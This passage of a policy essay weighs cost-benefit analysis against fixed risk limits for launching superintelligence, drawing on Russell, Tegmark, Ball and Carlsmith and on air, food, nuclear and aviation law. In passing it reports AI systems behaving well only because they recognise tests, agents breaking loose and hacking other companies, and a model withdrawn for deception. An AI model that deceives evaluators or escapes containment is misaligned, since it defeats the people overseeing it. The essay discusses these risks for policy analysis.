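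Many harms from today's AI fit Gans's assumption. A company may not discover that its chatbot gives bad medical advice until patients use it, but it can then withdraw the chatbot. A trial of a system that could take control may be as dangerous as a full launch. Developers can still learn something from weaker systems and from tests in isolation, so a rule might let them proceed faster as that evidence improves. But a weak system's good behaviour may be poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognised the test.

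If neither waiting nor a trial can reveal the danger safely, the decision again depends on the original probability. With these numbers, launching is better than never launching only if the chance of danger is below one in six, or about 17 percent. Launching is therefore the worse choice under the worried forecasters' estimate of 20 percent, but the better one under the AI researchers' estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

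## The case for not trading safety against delay

A launch with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe can pass a cost-benefit test if the benefits are large enough. Opponents of trading safety against delay think that getting the technology sooner could never justify such a risk. They treat safety as a condition that developers must meet before launching, however long the delay. If several options meet the condition, a government can still prefer the fastest or the cheapest.

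### Weighing a risk and limiting it

In cost-benefit analysis, the risk of catastrophe is one cost among others. Let B be everything an option gains, C its other costs, r its chance of causing a catastrophe, and L the size of that loss. The government chooses the option with the largest value of

B − C − r × L

With a fixed safety limit, R, the government makes the same comparison but considers only options for which

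r ≤ R

The two methods agree whenever the best option is under the limit. They disagree in the simplified waiting problem, where the risk of a launch starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year.

| Launch date | Risk of extinction at launch | Chance that a typical person survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
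| After 9 years | 20% | 64% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% |
| After 177 years | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

A government that wants as many people as possible to survive waits nine years before launching the AI. If it must limit the risk to 1 percent, it has to wait 39 years, and a typical person's chance of surviving drops to 37 percent. If the limit is 1 in 100 million, almost nobody alive today would see the launch.

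A more extreme rule would be to always choose the lowest risk and use other benefits only to break ties. Even a 177-year delay would then be too short, because the risk keeps falling a little each year. A fixed limit avoids this, since a developer whose system's risk is under the limit doesn't have to make it any safer.

### Where one in 100 million comes from

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a numerical limit on extinction risk. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes his argument that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. At a Munich conference that Koch describes in *Germansplaining*, Russell put the meltdown figure at one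 in a million and the extinction figure at one in 100 million.

The US legal limit on reactor risk is much looser than either meltdown figure. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, US regulators require that a design's calculated chance of core damage be at most 1 in 10,000 a year. The best plants now operating reach about one in a million, and those likely to be built in the next decade approach one in 10 million. Russell's figures therefore describe the best engineering, which is 100 to 1,000 times safer than the US requirement. The actual record is worse than any of these figures. The association, which represents the industry, counts three significant accidents in a little over 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,000 reactor-years.

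If Russell had started from the US requirement and made it 10 to 100 times stricter, he would have reached a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. But those multiples are small compared with the difference in deaths between a meltdown and extinction. Even if a meltdown killed 10,000 people, far more than the 30 who died within three months of Chernobyl, extinction would kill 820,000 times as many. Making the limit stricter in the same proportion would lower it to about one in 8 billion a year, even starting from the US requirement.

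Scaling the limit by deaths alone ignores the benefits, and a safe superintelligence might do far more good than a reactor. But loosening the limit for that reason means weighing safety against benefits again.

Russell has also defended the number without reference to nuclear power. In court testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. The comparison gives a sense of scale, because a new risk no larger than that from asteroids would hardly change humanity's prospects. But nobody chose the natural risk, so its size doesn't establish how much extra risk people should accept in return for a benefit.

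Koch reports Russell's claim that AI is 10 million times too dangerous, based on some chief executives' estimates that the risk is near one in ten. That compares a total risk with a yearly limit. Spread over ten years, a 10 percent risk would be about 1 percent a year, or a million times the limit, which matches the top of the range that Russell gave Whitworth.

The limit would also have to apply to the combined risk from all AI developers worldwide. Nuclear regulators apply their limits to each reactor separately, but ten equally risky AI developers would have to share one limit on extinction risk, so each could use only a tenth of it.

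### Proof before release

A government can put the burden of proof on developers without choosing a number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement, and suggested that regulators could begin by requiring proof that a system won't do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or revealing classified information. He considered these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

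*Affirmative safety* (2024) would require developers to show that the risk is below a set threshold. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial webinar summary, Russell would vary the threshold with the harm. A system that impersonated a human once a month might be tolerable, but the one-in-100-million limit would apply to extinction.

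The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows the risk. Suppose regulators can't tell whether a system has a 0.1 percent or a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The launch goes ahead if the law requires regulators to prove the system is dangerous, but not if it requires the developer to prove the system is safe.

Max Tegmark defended this approach against Dean Ball in a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wants companies to satisfy independent experts, as drug makers must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

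Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that more than 100,000 of the victims were in the United States. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Very few were American because an FDA reviewer refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, which supports Tegmark's argument better than his own figure does.

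But Tegmark also said that the experts would compare a drug's benefits with its harms and approve it if it was a net positive for Americans. That is cost-benefit analysis with the burden of proof on the company. Experts who applied it to AI could approve a system with a 2 percent risk of extinction if they expected enough cures. Someone who rejects that trade also needs a limit on risk that applies however large the expected benefits are.

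### Prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute organised in October 2025, is stricter. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Russell signed it, but Whitworth notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did not.

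The Statement gives no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so its signatories could disagree about when to lift the ban. Scientists might agree that the risk was 1 percent, and some of them would call that safe. Lifting the ban would also require public support, even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence was harmless.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence by international treaty. They wouldn't let developers try to pass a test instead, because they see no way to build a superintelligence safely with anything like present knowledge. Russell told Whitworth he thinks a safe superintelligence is possible by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that companies aren't following.

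A limit on acceptable risk can also require a ban. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) concedes that other measures might reduce the risk, but concludes that only an international ban would bring it to an acceptable level. The essay's author thinks extinction could be more likely than not. A reader who put the risk at one in a million might accept the same principle and see no need for a ban.

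### Irreversibility

Russell compares superintelligence to a plane that carries everyone on Earth and never lands. It has to work perfectly forever, though nobody has flown it before. Passengers on an ordinary plane are at risk for a few hours, but the risk from superintelligence continues indefinitely. A 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63 percent chance over a century, and a yearly risk of one in 100 million adds up to one in a million. Yearly limits therefore have to be much stricter than may first seem necessary.

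Aviation and nuclear power also became safer because engineers studied accidents and corrected the designs. Nobody could do that after human extinction, so proving safety in advance is more important for superintelligence than for planes. But it is also harder, because much of the evidence that a plane is safe comes from studying earlier crashes.

Less capable systems do provide some warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name, describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. People could still stop those agents and repair the damage, so developers had a chance to learn. But containment had failed with systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

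Irreversibility is a good reason to accept a long delay for the sake of safety, but it doesn't justify a delay of any length, because patients who die during the delay can't be brought back either. Extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, but an analyst can allow for that by making L larger, as Jones did. The argument is strongest against analyses that treat extinction as no worse than the sum of individual deaths.

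### Consent

Russell also objects that developers are endangering people who never agreed to it. He told Whitworth that people who want AI built as fast as possible have no right to risk human extinction without asking everyone else. In February 2026, he called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's life (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

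A patient who tries an experimental drug risks only their own life, while someone who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark cited a poll in which 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. Answers to such polls depend on the wording, and people might respond differently if the question mentioned cures. Still, that result is hard to interpret as public consent to the risk.

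Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians and power stations endanger their neighbours without asking them. Most people accept this because the risks are small and they benefit from cars and electricity themselves. A low limit can define how much risk anyone may impose without asking. On this reading, the argument from consent supports a limit better than it supports a permanent ban.

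People who want to live long enough for new treatments haven't consented to a delay either. The usual reply is that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. A company wrongs a stranger by gambling with their life, but not by failing to invent a cure. The reply is weaker when a government forbids others to develop the cure, because the government is then blocking a rescue. Blocking it could still be right, just as it would be right to stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, but that depends on how many people are at risk and how likely they are to be harmed.

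### Who decides and who supplies the numbers

AI companies would collect much of the profit from an early launch, while the whole world would share the danger. The companies' leaders say competition leaves them little choice. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does. Another chief executive told Russell that governments would act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and regarded that as the best case.

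This argument strongly supports taking the decision away from companies. It supports a fixed limit less clearly, because an impartial government could weigh the costs and benefits for everyone. Economists usually recommend making companies pay for the harm they cause, and Russell also favours legal liability. Liability can discourage ordinary accidents, but after human extinction no court would exist to order payment and nobody would be alive to receive it.

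The companies also hold most of the information about their systems. A developer seeking permission to launch under a cost-benefit test could understate the danger, overstate the benefits or exaggerate how soon a rival would catch up. Under a fixed limit on risk, only understating the danger would help, so regulators would have fewer claims to check. But they would depend even more on the risk estimate, and the developer would have a strong incentive to bring it just below the limit. Both approaches need independent reviewers.

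The public estimates from executives that Whitworth lists are all far above the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Amodei gave 25 percent, Elon Musk 20 percent and Google's Sundar Pichai 10 percent. Ball gave 0.01 percent in the debate, and later said he had made the number up on the spot because he didn't consider the concept serious. Even that figure, spread over a century, is one in a million a year, or 100 times Russell's limit. Someone as unworried as Ball would therefore have to oppose the limit or admit that AI doesn't yet meet it.

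### Whether a limit would hold

If developers can fall short of a safety standard by showing that delay is harmful, they have a reason to make that argument for every new model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar process in AI policy, where safety thresholds fell because governments had never settled how much risk was acceptable and advocates of rapid adoption could appeal to an arms race. The paper contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who, during the US arms race with the Soviet Union, developed early methods for deciding how safe reactors should be.

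A firm limit would give officials a simple answer to such appeals, and companies would see that lobbying for exceptions was a waste of money. But governments can weaken limits by redefining the risk, accepting optimistic measurements or exempting military projects. The pressure to weaken a limit would be especially strong if no company could meet it, because the whole industry would want it changed.

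Nuclear regulators considered costs as well as risk limits. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the first trial goals, which an advisory committee proposed in 1980. The committee set upper limits on risk, and wanted plants that met them to make further improvements if these cost less than $5 million per early death avoided. It also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once. The commission adopted safety goals in 1986, but as Travers (2001) notes in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, these were a policy statement, not a regulation.

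### Deaths during the delay

The main objection to a strict limit is that people die while developers try to meet it, which is why Bostrom denies that the present is safe. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a one in 100 million risk of extinction each year means 82 expected deaths a year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of all deaths, each year of waiting would mean about 6 million deaths. Someone who counts only expected deaths among people alive today can't justify the limit, so its defenders have to rely on consent, future generations or the special badness of extinction.

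A limit on the risk from AI alone might even make extinction more likely. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and a superintelligence would halve that chance but add a yearly risk of 0.01 percent of its own. The total would fall from 0.1 to 0.06 percent a year, yet Russell's limit would forbid the launch because the added risk is 10,000 times what it allows.

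Defenders could avoid this result by limiting the risk of extinction from all causes combined. They would then have to let developers claim credit for possibly preventing other disasters. Such claims are even harder to check than claims about a system's danger, and a company could use them to justify almost any launch.

#### The trade-off inside every limit

Critics also point out that any limit above zero already contains a trade-off. In the simplified waiting problem, a government with a 1 percent limit insists on a last year of waiting that lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points, during which 2.5 percent of people die. It therefore treats extinction as about 25 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. With a limit of one in 100 million, the ratio is about 25 million. Someone who cares about a vast number of future people might agree with that, but most voters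 have never considered it.

Supporters can accept the point and still want a limit. With a limit, a legislature would make the trade-off once, in public, before anyone knew which company would gain from an exception. Without one, officials would make it again for each product, under pressure from the company that built it. A government might want a fixed number for this reason, but the same reason doesn't support choosing one in 100 million instead of one in a million.

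A related objection is that a very small reduction in risk could justify an unlimited delay. Suppose developers could not get the risk below 1.1 in 100 million a year. They would exceed Russell's limit by about eight expected deaths a year, and they could never launch, even if the system would save millions.

Every limit has an edge like this, and nobody could measure a risk precisely enough for the case to arise in that form. If it did arise, the legislature could raise the limit. But raising it because the benefits were large would be the kind of trade the limit was supposed to rule out.

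### Whether anyone could show compliance

Nobody could confirm that systems meet a limit of one in 100 million a year by watching them run. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an event is rarer than that would take about 300 million years of operation without it. The nuclear industry has only about 20,000 reactor-years of experience. Its engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown from the ways a plant's parts can fail, and the results are uncertain. The advisory committee that proposed the 1980 goals doubted that anyone could demonstrate with very high confidence that the risk of melting fuel was much below 1 in 10,000, because of complications such as sabotage and earthquakes.

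Developers can't yet make a comparable calculation for AI. Russell testified that it is very difficult to reliably estimate the risk of extinction, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common numerical limits for AI companies from misuse scenarios, but there was too little evidence to set one for biological weapons. There is even less evidence about how a superintelligence might take control.

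In practice, Russell's limit would ban superintelligence until someone found a way to measure or guarantee its safety, and he seems willing to accept this. According to Stellar Moments, companies tell him that governments can't set any requirement on risk because nobody knows how to comply. Russell replies that the same excuse wouldn't work for a nuclear power station. He also imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people, and the companies can't guarantee safety because they don't know how the birds work. A regulator would ground the birds, and Russell suggests that developers may likewise have to give up training huge systems that nobody understands.

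Regulators could instead limit something they can measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes conservative thresholds, with a margin of safety, where reliable estimates are missing. For example, developers would have to act several steps before a system could copy itself. Regulators could enforce such a rule now, but they would still be guessing how much it lowered the chance of extinction.

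#### Ball's objections

Ball doubts that companies could prove a negative, such as that a system will never cause a disaster. He says aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts, such as the metal in the turbine blades, and for how the manufacturer manages risk, rather than asking for proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark agrees, and says companies could choose how to reach a required level of safety. Standards for parts work in aviation because engineers know how a cracked blade can bring down a plane, but AI researchers have no similar account of which part of a system would cause it to seize control.

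Ball also thinks a legal definition of superintelligence would cover useful systems. He expects that by about 2030 an AI could have solved the open problems of mathematics, compressed decades of science into a few years and outperformed human lawyers and programmers, without threatening anyone. A ban might forbid a model just two generations away because it sounded frightening.

Tegmark's answer is to define the harms that society won't accept and leave superintelligence undefined. That works well for a rule on release, because the developer has a finished system to test. It works less well for a ban on development, because officials must decide which systems to ban before there is anything to test. They would probably have to use a measure such as computing power, which could ban harmless systems, as Ball worries.

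Researchers may also have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) favours strict proof of safety, but accepts that a conclusive case may be impossible before developers have trained a very advanced model. Ball fears that a ban would leave this research to one approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments, with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He also doubts that enough countries would cooperate.

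A rule that covered only release would avoid the monopoly, but it would come too late if a system could escape during testing. Ball is fairly confident that companies would hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. In a recent case that fits his view, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Russell commented, "I think it's about time". The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but OpenAI could have decided otherwise, and its tests might miss a more skilful deceiver.

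### Building the ability to stop

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) takes a position between Bostrom's and Russell's. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He accepts that delay has downsides, both for people alive today and for a civilisation that faces other dangers, but still thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would hold back AI considerably as it became more powerful.

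Carlsmith's main proposal is to "build the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should develop the ability to slow down before they know whether they will need it. Safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that humanity survives some realistic cases only by slowing down, but still opposes any ability to do so, is in effect planning to die in those cases.

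This argument doesn't require a fixed limit. Someone who weighs costs and benefits should also pay for brakes if there is a reasonable chance of needing them, and they delay nothing until someone uses them. They would also be useful to Russell, because a government can't enforce a limit unless it can stop companies that exceed it.

Carlsmith worries most that an international system of restraint would concentrate power, or that democracies would give up ground to authoritarian states. He also shares Bostrom's worries about a political backlash and a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause. Computing power is fairly easy to control because advanced chips come from few suppliers, but better algorithms are much harder to stop. As these algorithms spread, developers could build increasingly capable systems with the chips that escape control, which might limit how long a pause could last.

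Carlsmith also distinguishes between stopping development and approving further steps once they are safe enough. Countries could agree to a halt without agreeing on how to test a system. To approve the next step together, they might have to share algorithms and other secrets with rivals. They could postpone that problem if the halt was secure. If development was continuing despite the halt, they would soon have to decide which systems were safe enough to build and how much risk to accept.

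## Laws that set safety limits without weighing cost

Some US laws already require regulators to set a safety limit without considering the cost of meeting it. Several are more than 50 years old, so they show how such limits work in practice. British workplace law and aircraft certification allow cost to be considered, but give it less weight or limit it to certain decisions.

### Air pollution

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants. Each limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia explained that the EPA should find the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit there. The agency can't consider the cost of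 compliance.

The companies and states challenging the EPA argued that a very strict limit could harm health, for example by closing factories and making workers poorer. Scalia accepted this, but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, through waivers and similar provisions. Justice Breyer added in a separate opinion that the EPA could still consider whether a limit would do more harm to health than good. Limiting ozone near the ground could do some harm, for instance, because that ozone may help prevent skin cancer.

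An AI law with the same wording would leave unclear whether regulators could consider deaths that occur because a rule delayed a cure. Those deaths are harms to health, but the harm comes from the loss of a product, much as it does when a factory closes. If judges treated the deaths as a cost of compliance, regulators would have to ignore them.

Regulators can consider cost after the EPA has set the limit. States can weigh it when they choose which controls to impose, and the EPA can give an area up to ten years to comply, plus two one-year extensions. In 1981 Congress let the agency give steelmakers up to three more years.

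Breyer saw a practical reason for leaving cost out at the start. Congress wanted to force industry to invent cleaner technology, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of something that doesn't exist yet. In 1970 a senator warned that a 90 percent cut in car emissions could destroy the car industry, but catalytic converters then achieved large reductions without such a disaster. A firm limit might similarly push AI developers to find safer designs, if such designs are feasible.

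Health evidence alone doesn't determine where to set a limit. Fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so every limit permits some illness. In 2024 the EPA lowered the yearly limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It chose a figure just below 9.3, the lowest average concentration in the main US studies that linked particles to illness. Its scientific advisers had recommended limits ranging from 8 to 11. Setting a limit on extinction risk would involve the same kind of judgement.

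Leaving out cost doesn't always make a limit stricter. The EPA publishes a cost-benefit analysis of each limit but can't use it to set the limit. For the 2024 limit, it estimated benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032 and costs of about $0.6 billion. Livermore and Revesz, in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards* (2014), found that the EPA often chose looser limits than its own cost-benefit analyses supported. Air quality law therefore offers little evidence about a case like superintelligence, where a strict limit might fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

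It does offer evidence on whether a limit can survive political pressure. Under President Trump, the EPA joined the companies and states asking a court to throw out the 2024 limit, partly because the agency had ignored costs. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, refused in June. Business groups and 25 states took the case to the Supreme Court in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that as limits fall, the evidence of harm becomes less certain and the cost of compliance rises.

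Congress could still change the law. Ripon Advance's *Carter's CLEAR Act advances to full House for action* reports that a House committee approved a bill on air standards by 27 votes to 23 in January. The bill would let the EPA consider, as a secondary factor, whether areas can likely meet a limit, according to Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*.

### Food additives that cause cancer

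The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, is stricter. If an additive causes cancer in people or animals, the FDA can't approve it. The agency can't consider the additive's benefits, or even how small the risk is. In 1987 a court applied a matching clause for colourings to two dyes, although the FDA had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and at 1 in 19 billion for the other.

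The clause also covered pesticides that became concentrated in processed food. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, pointed out that the clause could make food more dangerous, because the EPA might have to reject a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using older, more harmful ones.

In 1992 another court ruled that the EPA couldn't make exceptions for trivial risks, which put many common pesticides in danger of a ban. Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996 and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". For cancer, regulators usually take this to mean a lifetime risk of about one in a million. Some pesticides above that level can stay in use if they prevent a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply, but their lifetime risk can't be more than double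 the usual limit.

The original clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the rats develop cancer through a process that doesn't occur in humans.

One advantage of this kind of rule for AI is that regulators don't need to know the probability of a catastrophe. They could ban any system that copies itself without permission, one of the conditions Russell proposed in 2023. But they could repeat the mistakes made under the Delaney Clause by banning some harmless systems while allowing more dangerous ones that pass the test.

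### Nuclear power

US nuclear regulators must set a minimum level of safety without considering cost, but can apply a strict cost-benefit test to improvements beyond it. Judge Mikva (1987), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, based this reading on the Atomic Energy Act, under which every plant must provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Adequate protection still allows some risk, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or excuse an owner who can't afford to comply.

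The case concerned backfits, or safety changes to already licensed plants. Under a 1985 rule, the NRC would have counted cost whenever it redefined adequate protection, so the court struck the rule down. The court upheld a revised version in 1989, according to ELR's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). NRC guidelines on the revised rule require a backfit to improve safety substantially at a justified cost, unless a plant needs the change for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements.

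Suppose a new cooling system costs $50 million and would prevent harm worth $20 million. If a plant needs it for adequate protection, the owner must install it or close the plant. If the plant is already adequately safe, the system fails the cost test.

The result depends on what the NRC counts as adequate protection, which it has never defined with a single number. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power and treated this as part of adequate protection. In 2015 it declined to require filters on some reactors' emergency vents, after its staff found the safety gain too small to justify the cost. An AI law with two tiers would lead to the same disputes over what belongs in the minimum.

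Radiation rules also have two tiers, with fixed dose limits and a further duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing the duty but keeping the limits. The proposal responds to a 2025 executive order that, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), directed the NRC to reconsider both the duty and the theory behind it, that any dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. AIP, a physics organisation, reports that the NRC would keep the theory, which implies that doses below the limits still do some harm. In this case, pressure to deregulate has affected the flexible duty more than the fixed limits.

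### Whether nuclear safety rules cost lives

When the NRC decides what adequate protection requires, it doesn't consider where people would get electricity if a plant closed. In a 1973 decision that Mikva quotes, the agency's predecessor reasoned that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". Critics argue that strict rules killed people by making nuclear power so expensive that utilities burned coal instead.

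In *Electricity generation and health* (2007), Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, calculated that nuclear power would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if it had kept getting cheaper and growing rapidly, as it did early on.

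In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns. Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity. Where coal burning rose most, air pollution increased and babies weighed about 134 grams less at birth.

It is harder to show how much of the shift to coal was due to safety rules. US utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1975 to 1978, in the years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to much tighter rules. Regulators had already been adding requirements, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) linked roughly a third of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to safety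 requirements. Much of the rest came from causes such as less productive building work.

People at the time disagreed about whether the rules were too strict. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticized the NRC for not systematically considering improvements to older plants. In 1985, the head of the NRC's reform task force complained that backfits, or required changes to existing plants, had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe.

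Looser rules could also have caused more accidents, and accidents close reactors too. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the higher electricity prices that followed led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 deaths in 21 cities by 2014. They attribute these deaths to the shutdown, but a plant that had withstood the tsunami would also have prevented them.

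Another reply is that governments were too lenient with coal. Congress exempted many existing coal plants from the strict emission limits it imposed on new ones, which gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running. If coal had faced limits as strict as nuclear power's, fewer people would have died when utilities chose it.

Strict nuclear rules therefore probably caused deaths, though far fewer than Lang's total, which counts deaths from everything that slowed nuclear power. Regulators could have estimated the deaths from strict rules at the time, because coal plants were already running and researchers could measure their pollution. Deaths from delaying AI are much harder to estimate because they depend on treatments that nobody has invented.

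### The British test of gross disproportion

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. Judges compare the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. An employer can refuse a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

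A precaution that costs £5 million and would prevent deaths valued at £2 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But British nuclear inspectors have multiplied the benefit by about 2 for low risks to the public and by up to 10 for high ones. With a multiplier of 3, the employer would have to spend up to £6 million, so it would have to take the precaution.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, set out numerical bands of risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It normally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, unacceptable whatever the benefits. It usually requires no further reduction if the risk is below 1 in a million. Employers whose risks fall in between must keep reducing them until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

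A superintelligence with a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone would pose 100 times the risk allowed by the public limit. But a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would fall at the edge of the lowest band, because the bands measure the risk to each person separately. The regulator has a separate guideline for large accidents, which says an accident that kills 50 people should happen less than once in 5,000 years, but it has no guideline for extinction.

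The test also covers only some of the effects of delay. The judges in the coal case were thinking of the employer's own time and trouble, and harm to patients waiting for a cure would not obviously count.

### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration requires manufacturers to show that any system failure that would destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. The agency also prohibits designs in which a single failure could destroy the airliner, however unlikely that failure is.

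Engineers derived the number from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they limited each to one per billion hours.

High cost doesn't excuse a manufacturer from meeting this target, but the FAA does weigh costs when it writes new rules. It can also count deaths that a rule would cause elsewhere. In 2005 it decided not to require child seats for babies on planes, because some families would have avoided the extra fare by driving, which is more dangerous.

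The method works less well for software. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the target by testing a program, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate a program's chance of failure from its parts. The FAA instead checks how carefully a company wrote and tested the software. Reviewers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but they can't do this with a large AI model, which learns its behaviour from data.

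Even with ordinary software, the analysis can rest on a bad assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in a new control system on the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the model, and the FAA let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the system.

### Which conditions hold for advanced AI

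These regulators could count failures or calculate how likely they were. Epidemiologists compare death rates in clean and polluted cities, and nuclear engineers combine the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of an accident. Regulators can do something similar for common AI harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, but not for a superintelligence taking control.

They also had tests, such as air monitoring and feeding trials on rats, and most experts accepted what the results meant. AI developers test for dangerous abilities, but experts haven't agreed on what result would show that the risk of catastrophe is below a given level.

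In most of these cases, people could comply without giving up much. Food companies switched dyes, and carmakers fitted catalytic converters. Nuclear power was the main exception, because the usual alternative was coal. A limit on superintelligence would resemble the nuclear case if no developer could meet it and the technology would have saved many lives.

Regulators could also correct their mistakes. The EPA must review its air limits every five years, and the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. A legislature could relax a limit on superintelligence that proved too strict, as Congress did for pesticides, but it might not get the chance to tighten one that proved too loose.

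## Rules that price risk, cap it or slow development

A regulator who doesn't know what safety will cost has to decide what a rule should hold fixed. In 1974 Martin Weitzman, who later proved the dismal theorem, compared two options for problems such as pollution. The regulator can fix a price, such as a tax on each ton, and let factories decide how much to cut, or fix the quantity of pollution and let the cost vary.

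Suppose a tax of $50 per ton of pollution leads factories to cut 100 tons if cleaning is cheap, but only 50 if it is expensive. A rule requiring an 80-ton cut gets exactly that, but the last ton costs $40 to cut if cleaning is cheap and $80 if it is expensive. Weitzman showed that a fixed quantity works better when each further ton of pollution does much more harm than the last. A fixed price works better when harm rises evenly and the cost of cleaning climbs steeply.

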